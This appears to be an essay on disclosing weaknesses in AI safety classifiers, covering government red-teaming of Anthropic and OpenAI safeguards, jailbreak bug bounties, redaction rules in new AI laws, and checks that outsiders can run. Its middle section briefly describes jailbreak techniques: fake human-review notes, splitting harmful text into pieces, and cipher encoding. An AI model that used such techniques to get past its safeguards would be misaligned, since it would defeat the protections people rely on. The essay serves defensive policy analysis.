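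Disclosing a flaw can be useful even when it can't be fixed. Hall and colleagues give the example of organizations that published datasets after removing names, believing this protected people's privacy. Researchers then identified individuals in data from AOL and Netflix. No patch could make those datasets private again, but organizations became less willing to publish such data, and researchers developed differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what a dataset reveals about any one person. Disclosing an unfixable class of jailbreaks could similarly persuade providers to rely less on classifiers that judge each exchange alone.

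The UK AI Security Institute's search has already had some effect of this kind. The Institute shared its results with Anthropic and OpenAI before publishing part of the method. Even so, outside researchers tested batch-level monitoring against the search and found weaknesses that providers can now plan for.

### How AI differs from ordinary software

Publishing a cipher's algorithm gives cryptographers nearly everything they need to analyze it, but a classifier's architecture is much less informative. Hall and colleagues point out that a model's behavior depends on its training data, so outsiders can't properly analyze that behavior from the untrained model alone. Publishing the data, however, may create legal and privacy risks, and publishing the weights may expose parts of the data. For a weapons classifier, the training examples might themselves be dangerous.

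Published metrics are also easier to game. Suppose a regulator judges classifiers by their verdicts on 500 published requests. A developer could train its classifier on those requests until it got them all right, without improving it on others. Attackers could use the same list to learn which requests the developer had worked hardest to block. Yet Hall and colleagues also warn that outsiders who can't see the metrics will have a seriously incomplete understanding of the system. One compromise is to publish the test's method and results, but keep the requests private and replace them regularly.

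A jailbreak report may concern more people than a software bug report. Attacks can transfer between models, so telling only one company may leave others exposed. Hall and colleagues therefore caution against copying the security community's disclosure procedures unchanged, but they recommend its general approach of telling people in stages and eventually telling the public.

### What government testers receive

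In Park and Park's model, a closed system is equally hard for good and bad searchers to examine. A provider can change this with graded disclosure, giving different amounts of information to the public, vetted testers and regulators. Suppose the provider in the earlier example gave 40 more good searchers enough information to make the closed system worth examining. There would then be 60 good and 15 bad searchers, and the chance of a bad one finding a flaw first would fall from 43% to 20%. The extra competition might also drive away some bad searchers.

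There are far fewer than 40 government testers in practice, but they can have much more information than an ordinary searcher. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave both organizations the architecture of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities and its detailed content policy, including specific prohibited requests. The testers also saw the classifiers' scores in real time. They could practice on an unprotected model and then add safeguards step by step.

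A false note claiming that a human had reviewed a request could get it past an early classifier. Other attacks split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces or hid requests in ciphers. One universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges so effectively that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of patching that one attack.

OpenAI had a similar arrangement with the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, which explains a verdict in words, while a classifier gives only a score. OpenAI turned off account bans and some other protections so the testers could examine one part of the defense at a time. The testers submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change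 its product, its enforcement and its classifiers' training.

These arrangements follow Shannon's advice in testing without publishing the design, but the results don't show what an ordinary attacker could do. OpenAI notes that some failures would have been much harder to find without the testers' access and expertise. By the end of testing, finding a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many flags, which would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned.

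Neither company compared informed testers with uninformed ones who had the same skills and time, so it's unclear how many of these flaws the information helped testers find. Both accounts also come from the companies whose defenses the institutes tested.

After the Amazon report, Anthropic promised to share more with the US government. It will give government partners early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response. OpenAI wants the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems, with a stronger role for CAISI.

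Telling a government about a weakness also gives it a reason to act, and outsiders may be unable to judge whether the action was justified. On June 12, 2026, after learning of the Amazon report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

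Anthropic later tested the report's findings and concluded that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned on July 1. A customer who lost access for more than two weeks had to choose between the government's judgment of the risk and Anthropic's.

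### Bug bounties and confidentiality

Bug bounties let a provider recruit more people to look for flaws in its safeguards than a government team can supply. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute have supported these bounties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They hoped bounties would encourage responsible disclosure, but warned that sorting through the reports could take a lot of work. They left open how public the programs should be.

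The largest developers' programs for reporting jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are not very public. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety training program, and has reported jailbreaks himself. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. The two found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report such jailbreaks, and both required researchers to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars researchers from disclosing even jailbreaks it has fixed, unless the company consents. It's unclear whether a participant may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

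Some confidentiality is necessary because a working jailbreak can help an attacker until the provider blocks it. But this doesn't justify barring researchers from describing an attack in general terms after a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose allowing such descriptions, and letting researchers notify governments and other affected developers sooner.

Anthropic has shown that a more open program is possible. Anyone can report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 to the company without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other companies, but Anthropic doesn't pay them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened this program for cybersecurity because of government pressure after the export controls, since help with weapons of mass destruction is no less dangerous.

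Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI do less, excluding jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. How developers handle reports also affects how many honest researchers look for flaws in a system. Park and Park note that these researchers gain less from finding a flaw if they don't expect anyone to fix it, which would strengthen their result.

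A developer that grades reports about its own product has a reason to understate their severity. To make grading more consistent, Anthropic and several other companies have drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It scores a jailbreak on how much it helps an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily attackers could obtain it. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on the last measure.

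Counting confidentiality in a jailbreak's score is reasonable for deciding what to fix first, since a public jailbreak is more urgent than one that only its discoverer knows. But that score depends on secrecy, so it shouldn't be used to measure the defense's strength. Someone else may find the same jailbreak independently, and the weakness is just as serious whether or not the first person discloses it. A developer could avoid confusion by publishing two scores, one that counts confidentiality and one that assumes the technique is public.

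Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose eventually handing the grading to an independent clearinghouse. It would receive reports, notify every affected company and relevant government bodies, and publish how long fixes took. In computer security, the CERT Coordination Center, founded in 1988, coordinates disclosure in a similar way. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into the center's existing process. The clearinghouse would need strong security, because a database of unfixed jailbreaks for every major model would be an obvious target for theft.

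### What developers may redact

Recent laws require large developers to publish more about safety, but they also let developers leave out sensitive details.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission says this chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Signatories publish summaries of their safety framework and of their report on each model when this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They may leave out anything that would make their safeguards less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information. The EU's AI Office receives the model reports without redactions, unless national security law requires them.

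California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, according to AGORA's summary, *California SB 53 September 2025*. A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

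Lawmakers weakened some of the bill's other checks before passing it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. They also dropped the requirement that developers publish risk assessments of models they use only internally. Developers instead send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

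New York's RAISE Act also allows redactions. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to publish their safety protocol with "appropriate redactions", including ones that protect public safety or trade secrets. The state's attorney general could ask to see the protocol with only the redactions federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

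These rules let developers withhold dangerous details, but a trade secret exception can cover much more. Describing a particular disguise that a classifier misses would help attackers. Disclosing that testers found a serious weakness three months ago and that it remains unfixed would usually help them much less, but it would embarrass the developer more. This is why Schneier warned that companies can hide their weaknesses if nobody makes them disclose them.

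A developer could redact the method of an attack and still publish the result. For instance, readers learn almost nothing from "Testers found [redacted]", but "Testers found three universal jailbreaks in six weeks, and we have fixed two" gives them some idea of how strong the defense is without explaining how to break it. Disclosing that one jailbreak remains unfixed might encourage attackers to look for it, so the developer could reasonably wait a short time before publishing. But a delay with a fixed end is easier to justify than a permanent redaction. Someone who has read the full report should also confirm that the published result is accurate.

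### What an outsider could still verify

Davies, who leads the Institute's safeguard testing, told AI safety specialists in 2025 that it was hard for outsiders to follow what was happening with jailbreaking. Ordinary customers are in a worse position than those specialists. But secrecy affects some of a developer's claims much more than others.

| Developer's claim | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
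| The classifier rarely blocks harmless requests | Send a varied set of harmless requests and count the blocks |
| The classifier blocks a published category of harmful requests | Send requests from that category, if the usage policy permits it |
| A fix stops a reported jailbreak | The person who reported it can try it again, along with variations |
| Independent testers could not break the defense | Read the testers' own report, including what they could see and how long they tried |
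| Offline monitoring catches attackers | Very little without access to the provider's records |

The first two checks are easier if the developer has published what it intends to block. Anthropic did this for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, which are supposed to block requests to write malware or develop exploits but allow requests to debug code or fix known vulnerabilities. A researcher can compare this description with the model's behavior without knowing the classifiers' architecture or weights. An attacker can also learn from it that a request might pass more easily if it looks like debugging, though most attackers could probably have guessed that.

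Testing the second claim may put an honest researcher at risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that looking for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies, and that promises not to punish security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. A provider that wants outside scrutiny therefore has to protect these researchers, which it can do without revealing anything about its defense.

Outsiders can't check the last two claims themselves, so they have to rely on someone who has access. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is some evidence, because CAISI has technical expertise and has found serious flaws before. It would be more convincing if CAISI published its own account of what its testers knew, how long they worked and how many attacks succeeded, which it could do without explaining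 how to carry out an attack.

OpenAI has had outside assessors review its methods and evidence for some evaluations that were impractical for them to run themselves. Such a review can reveal a badly designed test, but the assessors have to trust that the developer's records are complete. To check monitoring, an assessor could instead run simulated attacks from ordinary accounts, without telling the monitoring team when, and report how many the team caught and how quickly.

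On the day a developer publishes a redacted report, it could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full version, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the text. An outsider without access to the full version could save the hash and give it to a regulator, who could compare it with the unredacted copy years later to check whether the developer had changed the report. This wouldn't prove that the original report was honest, but it would stop the developer from quietly removing a known weakness after an accident.
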